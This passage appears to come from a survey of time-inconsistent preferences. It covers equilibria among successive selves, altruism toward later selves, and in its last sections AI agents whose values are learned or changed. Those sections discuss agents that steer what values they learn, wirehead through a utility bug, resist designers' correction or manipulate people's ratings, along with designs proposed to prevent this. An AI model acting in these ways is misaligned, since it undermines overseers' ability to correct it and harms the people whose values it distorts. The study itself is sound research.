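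*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), which studies the same problem for artificial agents, gives an example with exactly two equilibria and suggests that the first self can choose between them because it moves first. But every self moves before its successors. Suppose a smoker who has just lapsed can declare a fresh start and choose "abstain" from tomorrow on. Then smoking today doesn't reduce later abstinence, so today's self takes the 0.65, and tomorrow's self can reason the same way. The good equilibrium survives only if selves can't choose again whenever they like. *Time Consistent Discounting* says that how selves would settle on an equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, and counts this question as a reason to give agents time-consistent preferences.

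### Searching by repeated prediction

Even when there is only one equilibrium, an agent has to find it. A natural method, called policy iteration, is to guess what later selves will do, work out the best response, assume that they will respond in that way too, and repeat. For a time-consistent agent, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) studies policy iteration when the selves disagree, in problems that may have infinitely many states and unbounded rewards.

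They first smooth the problem. To each period's reward they add λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions. Each prediction V then has exactly one best response, in which the probability density of action a is proportional to

exp([g(i, a) + Σ_j p(j | i, a)·V(j)] / λ).

Better actions are more likely, and the probabilities change continuously even when two actions change places in the ranking. An infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium. Cao and Wang then let λ shrink to zero and obtain a randomised equilibrium of the original problem.

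Their convergence result requires strong discounting. Suppose that the discount weights are a mixture of exponentials ρ^k in which no ρ exceeds ρ₀. Under some further conditions on rewards and transitions, each round of policy iteration multiplies the distance from equilibrium by at most

θ = (C₁·ρ₀/λ) / (1 − C₀·ρ₀),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that don't depend on ρ₀, and C₀·ρ₀ is below 1. If θ is also below 1, the procedure is a contraction, so the smoothed problem has a single equilibrium and the error shrinks exponentially. A small ρ₀ helps because a self that cares little about the future responds little to predictions about it. A large λ helps too, but it moves the answer further from an equilibrium of the original problem. Cao and Wang illustrate the result with six states, weights of ½·0.85^k + ½·0.10^k and λ = 2.5, and there the error does fall exponentially.

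Their counterexample has only two states, living in a bad apartment and having moved out. Each period in the apartment has a payoff of −2, and moving out subtracts another 4, after which all payoffs are 0. The action a, from 0 to 1, is the probability of moving out this period. A payoff k periods away has discount weight ½·0.99^k + ½·0.01^k. These weights start 1, 0.5, 0.490, 0.485, much like quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2. The entropy weight λ is 0.01.

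Let x be the value that today's self places on still being in the apartment tomorrow. Apart from the small entropy term, choosing a is worth −2 − 4a + (1 − a)x, so moving out is better than staying only if x is below −4. Cao and Wang start the iteration at x = 0.

| Round | Predicted x | Best response | x if every self responds this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stay | −81.7 |
| 2 | −81.7 | move out | −3.04 |
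| 3 | −3.04 | stay | −50.6 |
| 4 | −50.6 | move out | −3.04 |

In the first round, the self thinks that being there tomorrow will bring no loss, so it stays. But if every self stays, the person will be there for a very long time, which is worth −81.7, so the self in the second round moves out. If every self would do the same, being there tomorrow means losing 6 once, which today's self counts as only 3. (The entropy term accounts for the extra 0.04.) So in the third round it seems better to wait, for a loss of 2 + 3 = 5, than to lose 6 by moving out today. But if every self waits, the person is stuck again. The value is now about −51 rather than −82 because the preference for staying is weaker, so the entropy term leads each self to move out about 1 percent of the time.

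From here on the predictions alternate between about −3.04 and a value between −51 and −50. Each prediction is wrong because it removes the reason for the behavior it predicts. If later selves will move out, today's self can leave the move to them, but if they won't, today's self has to act.

An equilibrium lies between these extremes, at x ≈ −3.998, where the self is almost indifferent and moves out with a probability of about 0.49. It is the only equilibrium among policies that treat every date alike. The iteration can't settle there because, near it, each round multiplies a small error more than tenfold and reverses its direction. Moving only halfway towards each new value stopped the contrary agent's alternation, but here a small error would still grow more than fourfold each round.

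If the policy may depend on the date, the problem without the entropy term has other equilibria. Suppose that every third day is a moving day. Waiting costs 2 + 3 = 5 on the day before a moving day and 5.94 two days before. Both are less than the 6 it costs to move out immediately, so the self waits. On a moving day, waiting for the next one would cost 6.89, so the self moves out. The selves can coordinate on any of three such schedules, but the problem does not determine which one.

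A last date makes the search for an equilibrium much easier. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* that policy iteration with an entropy term converges exponentially for a broad class of continuous-time problems that end at a fixed date. The agent can start from almost any smooth guess, whereas an earlier result for a particular investment problem required a first guess close to an equilibrium that the agent might not know. Since Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the distance to an equilibrium that might not exist, they showed that successive guesses get closer and closer to each other. Their proof covers cases in which the agent controls the average direction of a random process but not how much it fluctuates. The discrete version shows why an end date helps. After one round, the last self's action is right whatever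 the first guess was. After two rounds, the last two selves' actions are right, and so on.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) breaks the search for an equilibrium into a series of easier problems. The agent guesses the functions that describe its later evaluations, solves the ordinary time-consistent problem that results, uses the solution to correct the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

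Other recent work extends the theory beyond discounting. In *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026), preferences change with the agent's situation, as when people become more willing to take risks as they get richer. The agent then needs a separate value function for each situation from which it might look ahead, and the paper gives equations that characterise the equilibrium in terms of these functions. In *Variance strikes back*, Possamaï and Rossato (2025) consider many players, each in conflict with their own later selves, so an equilibrium has to hold both among each player's successive selves and between players.

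In continuous time, researchers also disagree about what should count as an equilibrium. A self that lasts only an instant can't affect anything, so the definitions let it depart from the policy for a short interval. The usual definition uses only the rate at which the self gains as the interval shrinks to nothing, and Huang and Zhou showed that a policy can pass this test even though a short departure would make the self better off. They proposed a stricter definition, but Possamaï and Rossato note that equilibria that meet it don't always exist. Whether a policy is an equilibrium also depends on which departures a self may consider. In *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount*, Jia, Liang and Luo (2026) construct a policy for a firm that chooses how much effort to put in and when to pay dividends. The firm can't improve on the policy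 by changing either choice alone, but it can by changing both at once.

### Today's choice as evidence about later ones

None of this explains why a smoker who has lapsed can't simply declare a fresh start. The psychiatrist George Ainslie's answer is that people aren't certain what policy they follow and partly infer it from what they do. In his *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009), a dieter who eats a piece of chocolate gains no noticeable weight but becomes less confident of keeping to the diet. This lowers the diet's expected benefits, which were the main reason to resist chocolate, so the dieter has less reason to resist the next piece. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction because the forecast influences the choices being forecast.

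He compares the successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. People in such a game can punish a defector, whereas later selves have no motive to punish an earlier one. But later selves may lose faith in the rule and follow their own short-term interests, which threatens the earlier self as much as punishment would.

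The forum post *On Defecting On Yourself* applies the idea to a sober alcoholic who would most like to have one last binge and then quit. After the binge, he finds it harder to believe that he will quit tomorrow. The post concludes that the only equilibria are to abstain forever or to give in every time. But the smoker in the example above could also follow the rule "Smoke only on Sundays, and give up the rule if I ever break it," which is an equilibrium too because no self would gain by departing from it.

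Ainslie's account of why such rules work depends on hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value is its size divided by the sum of a constant and the delay multiplied by an impatience factor. If the constant and the impatience factor are both 1 and delays are in weeks, a reward of 6 now beats a reward of 10 next week, which is worth only 5 today. But if the person regards today's choice as settling the same choice for five weeks in a row, the five smaller rewards are worth 13.7 in total today and the five larger ones 14.5, so it is better to wait.

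Experiments provide good evidence that grouping choices makes people more patient. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between a smaller amount of money or pizza right away and a larger amount a week later. Students who chose afresh each week for five weeks took the smaller amount much more often than those who decided for all five weeks at the start. Ainslie and John Monterosso found the same pattern in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water, so the effect doesn't depend on culture or on advice about willpower.

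But in these experiments, the experimenter tied the choices together. Ainslie's theory requires people to do this for themselves, just by seeing one choice as a sign of the next. The most direct evidence is that students became moderately more patient when Kirby and Guastello suggested to them that each week's choice predicted the later ones. Ainslie accepts that this part of the theory is hard to test with controlled experiments, and relies mostly on thought experiments and on what people commonly report about willpower.

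A skeptical smoker could reply that today's cigarette doesn't cause tomorrow's. Perhaps both are symptoms of a weak will. If so, abstaining today would be good news about the smoker's character but wouldn't change what happens tomorrow, so the smoker might as well enjoy the cigarette.

That reply is right if the only link between the choices is a fixed trait. But in Ainslie's account, the choices are also linked causally. Tomorrow's self remembers what today's self did, and the memory changes what it expects later selves to do, and so what is worth doing. This link is weak in someone who soon forgets a lapse, or who is so sure of succeeding or failing that one more cigarette wouldn't change their mind. It is strongest in people who are unsure of themselves. Ainslie expects sudden cravings to be worst in the same people, since a craving is most likely to lead to a lapse when a person's resolve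 is weak or moderate.

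## When a self values the well-being of its later selves

The smoker's selves value what happens to later selves, such as their pleasures and their coughs. People can also care how well off their later selves will be, as those selves will judge it. Suppose Ruth could take a long holiday on credit next year. If today's Ruth cares only about what next year's Ruth consumes, she counts just the holiday. If she cares how well off next year's Ruth is, she must also count how that Ruth will feel about the debt, and so about the later Ruth who has to repay it. Today's valuation then includes next year's, which may include a later one.

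Economists have mostly studied this in families, where each generation cares about its descendants. In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici (2017) call altruism pure if it concerns later generations' total utility, not just their utility from consumption. They call it direct if it includes every later generation's utility, not just the next one's.

### Two selves

Let U₁ and U₂ be the well-being of two selves, with

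U₁ = x₁ + a·U₂ and U₂ = x₂ + b·U₁.

Here x is what a self gets from its own period, and a and b measure how much it cares about the other self. If b is 0, the second self is a base case, since U₂ is just x₂. If a retired Ruth is glad that her younger self had a good life, b is positive, and the definition is circular even though there is a last self. Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ + ab·U₁, so

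U₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − ab) and U₂ = (x₂ + b·x₁)/(1 − ab).

Alternatively, one can go on substituting forever:

U₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)·(1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …).

A commenter on the forum post *Taking into account another's preferences* compares these terms to reflections in a pair of mirrors. When a and b are not negative, the series has a finite sum only if ab is below 1, in which case the sum matches the formula.

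With a = b = 2 the series grows without limit, but the formula still gives an answer, U₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3. Under this solution, anything good that happens to either self lowers the well-being of both. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call it absurd and cite David Pearce's 1983 explanation. If x₁ falls by 1, U₁ should at first fall by 1. That lowers U₂ by 2, which lowers U₁ by another 4, and both keep falling. The formula gives the only values that satisfy both equations, but this process of adjustment does not lead to them.

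Other systems have no solution or more than one. If a, b, x₁ and x₂ are all 1, each self would have to be better off than the other by 1, which is impossible. If each self's well-being is the square root of the other's, both can be 0 or both can be 1. Similarly, two people who love each other could be happy together or unhappy together, with nothing else in their lives determining which.

One self may also resent another, which makes a weight negative. In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) ask what happens if the parties slightly misjudge each other's well-being and keep reassessing it. With two parties, their judgments return to the solution if ab is between −1 and 1. The table gives some examples with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

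| a | b | ab | U₁ | U₂ | Repeated reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | converges |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | converges |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none | grows without limit |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 | moves ever further away |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | swings ever more widely |

The second row shows that one self may care a great deal about the other if the other cares little in return. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses dominant-diagonal matrices to study when a system like this, with any number of people, yields a unique utility for each over what everyone consumes. Here the condition is that we can choose units of well-being so that the weights each self places on the others add up to less than 1. In the second row, measuring U₁ in units four times as large turns the weights 3 and 0.2 into 0.75 and 0.8. Infinite matrices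 can pose problems, such as having more than one inverse, but Bergstrom shows that the theory extends satisfactorily to endless generations.

### A line of selves with no end

Now suppose that each self cares directly about the well-being of every later self, and only of later ones:

V_t = u_t + αδ·V_{t+1} + αδ²·V_{t+2} + αδ³·V_{t+3} + …

In this formula δ discounts well-being, not consumption. The self's choices depend on the weight w_k that V_t implicitly gives to u_{t+k}, the utility of consumption k periods away. Tomorrow's consumption enters only through tomorrow's self, so w_1 = αδ. Consumption two days away enters through that day's self, which contributes αδ², and through tomorrow's self's concern for that self, which contributes αδ × αδ, so w_2 = αδ²(1 + α).

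In general, concern can reach a day k periods off by any route that stops at some of the k − 1 selves in between and skips the others. Each route covers the same distance, which gives δ^k, and has one factor of α for the final step and one more for every stop. Stopping at a given self multiplies the weight by α and skipping it multiplies it by 1, so adding up all the routes gives a factor of 1 + α for each self in between:

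w_k = αδ^k(1 + α)^(k−1).

This is exactly quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with β = α/(1 + α) and a long-run discount factor of δ(1 + α), because

[α/(1 + α)]·[δ(1 + α)]^k = αδ^k(1 + α)^(k−1).

If α = 1 and δ = 0.45, then β is 0.5 and the long-run factor is 0.9. The weights on consumption are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on. Ruth can therefore care about the well-being of all her later selves, discount it steadily, and still put off her tax return.

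The weights shrink only if δ(1 + α) is below 1, or equivalently, if the total weight on later selves' well-being, αδ/(1 − δ), is below 1. When this holds, the recursion is a contraction on bounded valuations, so it has exactly one bounded solution. With α = 1 and δ = 0.6, the total weight is 1.5, and the same problem arises as with a = b = 2. If u is 1 on every day, then V = 1 + 1.5·V, which gives V = −2. Doubling every self's consumption utility lowers V to −4.

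Even when the condition holds, the restriction to bounded solutions matters. Take α = 1 and δ = 0.45 again, and suppose that no self ever gets anything, so u is always 0. One solution is V = 0 for every self. Another is V_t = (1/0.9)^t, which grows without bound. It works because the weighted sum of later selves' well-being is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) times today's, which equals today's. Each self is well off only because its successors will be even better off, and each predicts their well-being correctly. A last date removes this solution, since the last self has no successors and its well-being must therefore be 0.

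Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, derived the link with quasi-hyperbolic discounting from a more general rule. Any set of weights on consumption corresponds to exactly one set of weights m_k on well-being:

m_1 = w_1, and m_k = w_k − (m_1·w_{k−1} + m_2·w_{k−2} + … + m_{k−1}·w_1).

The subtraction removes the concern that already comes through nearer selves. Sáez-Martí and Weibull applied the rule to an estimate from annual American data, with β = 0.55 and a long-run factor of 0.96. The result is an α of about 1.22 and a δ of about 0.43, so this supposedly short-sighted person puts slightly more weight on later selves' well-being than steady discounting would. They also ask whether it means anything that estimates of β fall near 1/2, the value at which α is 1, but advise against taking the question too seriously because the estimates probably depend on the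 length of the period.

Sometimes the subtraction leaves a negative weight. Suppose each day's self gives the next day's consumption a weight of 0.8 and all later consumption no weight. If today's self valued tomorrow's well-being at 0.8 and gave no weight to the well-being of later selves, it would give consumption on the day after tomorrow a weight of 0.64, because tomorrow's self cares about that day. To reduce this to zero, today's self must give the well-being of that day's self a weight of −0.64, which means wishing that self ill. Sáez-Martí and Weibull call this spite and prove that it never arises if the ratio of each consumption weight to the previous one never falls. Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting meet this condition, as do many hyperbolic formulas. The published article, *Discounting and altruism to future decision-makers* (2005), concludes that many, but not all,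 of the discount functions economists use are consistent with pure altruism toward later decision-makers.

### Caring only about the next self

A self that cares directly only about its immediate successor has well-being V_t = u_t + γ·V_{t+1}. Each later self matters to it only through the selves in between, so the weight on consumption k periods away is γ^k. This is exponential discounting, and it causes no inconsistency, because today's self cares about the future only through V_{t+1}, which is what tomorrow's self tries to maximise. If today's self also cares directly about the selves after tomorrow's, it wants tomorrow's self to leave them more than tomorrow's self will choose to.

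Caring about the next two selves is enough to make today's self and tomorrow's disagree. Sáez-Martí and Weibull consider a self that values the well-being of its next two successors at 0.6 and 0.36. The number of routes to each later day, in steps of one or two days, follows the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Each route to day t adds 0.6^t to the weight on that day's consumption, so the weights are 0.6, 0.72, 0.648, 0.648 and 0.622. Today's self therefore gives more weight to the day after tomorrow than to tomorrow, but tomorrow's self will give its own consumption a weight of 1 and the next day's 0.6.

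Concern for the past is less disruptive. Bergstrom extends Miles Kimball's theory of two-sided altruism, in which each generation cares about the one before it as well as the one after. If V_t = u_t + 0.6·V_{t+1} + 0.15·V_{t−1}, with no first or last self, the implied weight on consumption is multiplied by 2/3 with each day into the future. This factor is above 0.6 because today's self cares about yesterday's, who was looking forward to tomorrow. Because the factor is constant, the selves agree about every choice that is still open.

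### Reading generations as selves

These derivations take consumption as given. When the selves also choose how much to consume, each must predict both what its successors will do and how well off they will be. Debraj Ray's *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism* (1987) proves that such predictions can be right, in a model where each generation may care about the utilities of any number of its successors. In this model, a savings rule and a function from a generation's wealth to its utility together form a fixed point. If all descendants follow the rule and have the utilities the function assigns them, the present generation also does best by following the rule, and its utility is then the one the function assigns it.

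Ray also found equilibria in which every generation could have consumed more. Such waste is possible only if generations care about descendants beyond the next one. Ray and Vohra's main theorem doesn't rule it out. They prove that if people affect one another only through their well-being, and the system of valuations behaves well, no change from an equilibrium can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Heifetz and colleagues explain that the theorem doesn't cover people who draw on a common stock, because one person's consumption then directly limits another's. Successive selves living off the same savings draw on a common stock.

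Galperti and Strulovici derive their preferences from axioms and find that the weight on one generation's consumption generally depends on what other generations consume. Suppose a self values the next self's well-being by its square root, and that well-being is the sum of the next two periods' utilities. If these are 4 and 0, a small increase in the next period's utility has a weight of 0.25 per unit. If they are 4 and 12, the weight is only 0.125, because the next self is already well off thanks to its own successor. Galperti and Strulovici show that quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the only case without this dependence. The fixed weights αδ^k(1 + α)^(k−1) are therefore a special case, which results from well-being entering V_t linearly.

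Results about generations carry over to successive selves when each generation acts once, in order, looks only forward, and passes its wealth to a single successor, because the algebra is then the same. Sáez-Martí and Weibull write about selves from the start. But some family models include features that a single life lacks. Parents usually can't borrow against their children's earnings, whereas a person can often borrow against their own, so a theorem that rules out negative bequests applies only to someone who can't go into debt. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017), in *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, find that when generations overlap and people care about the well-being of both their immediate ancestors and their immediate descendants, impatience increases with distance, the reverse of Ruth's bias. The conflict they describe is between present and future governments, each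 representing everyone then alive, which has no counterpart in one person's life unless several selves exist at once.

Unlike a generation, a self has no natural length, which creates a further difficulty. Dividing Ruth's life into days rather than years changes how much of her future belongs to her present self and how much to later selves. Sáez-Martí and Weibull note that as the periods get shorter, each self's life span shrinks to zero, and weights on selves' well-being no longer seem to make sense. Weights on consumption don't have this problem.

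### Does this count the same consumption twice?

With α = 1 and δ = 0.45, Ruth gives the day after tomorrow a weight of 0.405. Half of that weight comes directly from her concern for that day's self, and half comes through her concern for tomorrow's self. One might object that she counts the same dinner twice.

The objection is strong against adding up the selves' well-being to find what is best for the whole person. In the sum of V_0, V_1 and V_2, a unit of utility today counts for 1, one tomorrow for 1.45 and one the day after for 1.855, because more selves have looked forward to the later ones. Bergstrom (2006) argues that a cost-benefit analysis should count only people's private valuations as benefits if their concern for others respects those others' private preferences. Suppose a couple can buy a car for $10,000. Each would pay $4,000 for their own use of it and $2,000 for the other's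 enjoyment. These amounts total $12,000, but if they split the price, each pays $5,000 for something privately worth $4,000. Each loses $1,000 and is also sorry about the other's loss.

The objection is weaker against Ruth's own preferences. The number 0.405 is how much she would give up today for something two days away, and it would be the same if she cared only about consumption and happened to weight it that way. We therefore can't tell from her choices which kind of concern she has. Sáez-Martí and Weibull think the mistake is to weigh only later consumption. In their view, someone who does this suffers from "second-order myopia", because they ignore that a dinner on Thursday also makes Wednesday's self better off.

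Whether Thursday's dinner makes Wednesday's self better off depends on what well-being is. If Ruth will spend Wednesday happily looking forward to the dinner, that pleasure is a second good, and she is right to count both. But if V only records how Wednesday's self ranks the options, nothing extra happens on Wednesday, and the weight the dinner gets through Wednesday's self needs another justification, such as respect for that self's priorities. Ruth could show that respect by caring directly about tomorrow's self alone, whose ranking already takes account of every later day.

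## Agents that expect their values to be changed or learned

Ruth's selves mostly disagree about when things should happen. People also change what they value, as when someone comes to love a job they took reluctantly. Designers may want an artificial agent to keep learning its values from people after it has started work. An agent that foresees such a change must decide whether to judge its options by its current values or its later ones. It may also be able to influence what those later values are.

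### Steering what one will learn

An agent that learns its values by asking questions already has some values, and those values affect what it asks. It could ask the person most likely to give a convenient answer, or wait until that person is tired. Armstrong (2015) calls this motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*.

In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the right thing to do is bake cakes and a 50% chance that it is kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing and 0 if it isn't. If the agent doesn't ask which is right, it will kill three people, because the expected value of doing so is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while that of baking a cake is 0.5. If it asks, it will accept the answer completely.

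If the agent considers both answers equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because it will do the right thing whichever answer it gets. It should therefore ask. But a programmer can easily write a formula that judges both outcomes by the agent's current 50–50 weights, even though the agent will have no doubts once it has the answer. With this formula, the agent predicts its later actions correctly but calculates the value of asking as 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, so it decides not to ask.

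Correcting the formula isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay at 50–50 until it hears the answer, so it prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would even give something up to get the answer.

Armstrong gives two conditions that together prevent this. The agent must judge each possible future by the values it would have in that future. And for every possible utility function u and every action a, the probability it expects to give u after taking a must equal the probability it gives u now:

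E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct).

The second condition is modeled on a rule about evidence. Someone who knows that new evidence will make them certain of rain should be certain already. Likewise, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain that cake is right. It will bake a cake whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

This equation must also hold conditional on any fact the agent might learn. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. Its expected utility is 1.5, since it will choose whichever is easier. A reliable source offers to tell it whether the easy option or the hard one is right, and the agent knows the answer will be the hard one. Hearing this would reduce its expected utility to 1, so it avoids the source. The probability that cake is right would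 still be 1/2 on average, but the conditional probabilities would change. For example, if cakes are easy, the probability that cake is right would fall from 1/2 to 0.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who will ask one parent whether to value being a banker, which would bring a reward of 10, or a doctor, which would bring 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing what to value. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't change the odds and the process is unriggable, but other unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before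 the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. This doesn't change its even chance of wanting white to win, but it makes the reward easier to get, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues require the process to be uninfluenceable, which means that a fact beyond the agent's control determines the right values and the agent only discovers it. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree.

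### An agent that doesn't mind changing

Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the two conditions, and offers a cruder design. When the agent switches from utility function u to utility function v, its program replaces u with

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps u, and 3, as measured by v, if it switches to v. Its new utility is v − 3 + 10, which it also expects to be 10. If it found a way to make v worth 300, the program would subtract 300 instead of 3. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch, hastening it or steering it towards a v that is easier to satisfy. After the switch, the added and subtracted numbers are constants, so the agent maximises v. The signal to switch passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it forever, so that "no switch" is a possible outcome.

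Until the switch, an agent made indifferent in this way plans as though it will never switch, because its compensation depends on how well it would have done by the standard of u if it had never switched. Suppose it can gain 5 by that standard now or 6 later, but will switch in between. It waits for the 6 and never collects it, because by then its values have changed. It behaves like Strotz's naive agent even though it predicts the switch correctly. For the same reason, it will sacrifice everything it is about to value for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong also notes that it may not preserve the mechanism that updates its values, and may create other agents that lack one. It also has no desire to learn new values, and giving it one would undo the indifference.

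### Being offered an easier goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can rewrite their own utility function. One of their agents plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. They compare three ways of valuing an action a that also selects the agent's next utility function u_{t+1} and, through it, its next policy π_{t+1}:

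Hedonistic: Q(a) = E[u_{t+1}(h) + γ·V^π(h)]

Ignorant: Q(a) = E[u_t(h) + γ·V^π(h)]

Realistic: Q(a) = E[u_t(h) + γ·V^{π_{t+1}}(h)]

Here h is the history including this step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of what follows, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have after that step, while the other two score every step by their present one. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a new utility function will make it act differently.

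Suppose good play earns 0.6 per step on average, careless play earns 0.1, and γ = 0.9. A constant utility of c per step is then worth 10c.

| Agent | Keep the old goal | Switch to the easy one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | switch |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | keep |

The realistic agent foresees that it would have no reason to play well after switching, so switching is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well and may damage itself by accident. Once the hedonistic agent has switched, it may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from switching it back.

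Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The proof works by induction forward from the first policy, so it doesn't need a last date. At each step, an optimal policy would not choose a successor that might do worse by the original utility function, because that choice would have a lower value.

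The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and discounts bounded utilities exponentially. It also assumes that neither the utilities nor the agent's predictions of what it will observe depend on the modifications themselves. The result covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

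The agent must also optimise perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. With discount factor γ, the most it can have lost by step t is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ). If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first figure passes 10, the most any agent could obtain, at step 67. The loss can grow this large because discounting makes distant harm look small, so a modification that will be disastrous much later can count as a tiny error today. By contrast, if an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by 0.01, its worst-case loss stays around 0.2 however long it runs. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly.

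The realistic agent turns down the easier goal because it judges the future by its present values. The cake-or-death agent with the faulty formula refused to ask its question for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistaken utility function. If learning meant replacing its utility function, the agent would also modify itself to stop learning. The conflict disappears if the agent's goal from the start is to satisfy whichever values are correct, because an answer then changes its beliefs but not its goal. This works only if the agent can't influence which values count as correct.

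### Predicting one's own values from experience

A realistic agent has to work out what its modified self would do. In 2014, Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, pointed out that an agent deciding whether to get a faster computer can't do this by simulation, because its slow computer can't calculate in time what the fast one would. His self-modelling agent learns from its own record instead. At each step it does the following:

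1. For every past step, it adds up the discounted utilities it has received from then until now. It divides the total by 1 − γ^n, where n is the number of steps included, to estimate what an endless run would be worth. With γ = 1/2 and utilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the first step's value is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/0.875, or about 0.69.
2. It adds these values to its record of actions and observations.
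3. It looks for the program that best explains the whole record, treating a program as half as likely beforehand for each extra bit of length.
4. For each action it could take next, it uses this program to predict the value it will record for that step.
5. It takes the action with the highest predicted value.

The agent never looks beyond its next action. If its values have risen each time it got a better computer, the program can predict that they will rise again, without any account of what the improved agent would do. Similarly, people can estimate how strong a chess program will become with a deeper search by comparing its ratings at shallower depths. (Self-AIXI, a later idealised agent, learns to predict its own actions.)

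In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) claims that this self-model contains no circularity because the agent, with its limited history and resources, learns only an approximate model of itself. The basic design does avoid circularity, but the reason is the order of its calculations. The agent derives the values from utilities it has already received, the program from those values, and the action from the program, and the action enters the record only at the next step. Even an exact model would therefore cause no circularity.

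Approximating every part of an agent does not prevent circularity when its utility function is defined in terms of its learned model, as in Hibbard's earlier paper. The recorded values then depend on the utility function, the utility function on the model, and the model on the recorded values. Hibbard breaks the circle by calculating utilities with the model from an earlier step, which serves as a base case.

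A calculation can finish and still give wrong predictions. The recorded values come from when the agent acted on earlier models, so they may mislead it if it now acts differently. If it has always taken the five-dollar bill, it has no recorded value for taking the ten.

People's values also change, which creates a further problem if the utilities are people's ratings of how the world is going. Hibbard sees a dilemma over which moment's values to use. If the ratings use people's values from just before each action, the agent keeps up with changes in those values, but it can also raise later ratings by making people easier to please. If all the ratings use people's values from a single moment, the agent gains nothing by changing people. But its program also tells it to move that moment forward as time passes. The agent has a reason to delete this instruction, because following it would mean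 serving later values instead of the ones it is trying to satisfy now. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats motivated value selection as one case of this conflict between an agent's utility function and the agent's definition.

Hibbard chooses the first option and adds a filter. For each past action, the agent compares how people before the action would rate what followed with how people at each later moment would rate the same events. In the strictest version, the agent records a value of 0 for the action if any later rating would be higher than the earlier one. One looser version uses the average difference between the ratings, and another uses the trend in the differences over time. For example, if the later ratings differ from the earlier ones by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, the action fails the strict test but passes the other two.

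The filter doesn't account for why ratings rose, so it also penalises an action that taught people to appreciate something good, or one that merely came before an unrelated change in their tastes. It applies only to past actions, so it prevents future manipulation only if the agent's model generalises correctly from them. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will do so, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

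### Whose preferences should count?

People face the same question about their own lives. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. The conservation job suits her present values and wouldn't change them. Police work doesn't suit her present values, but it would lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation does now. Suppose she now values conservation at 6 and police work at 3, and that as a police officer she would value conservation at 4 and police work at 7.

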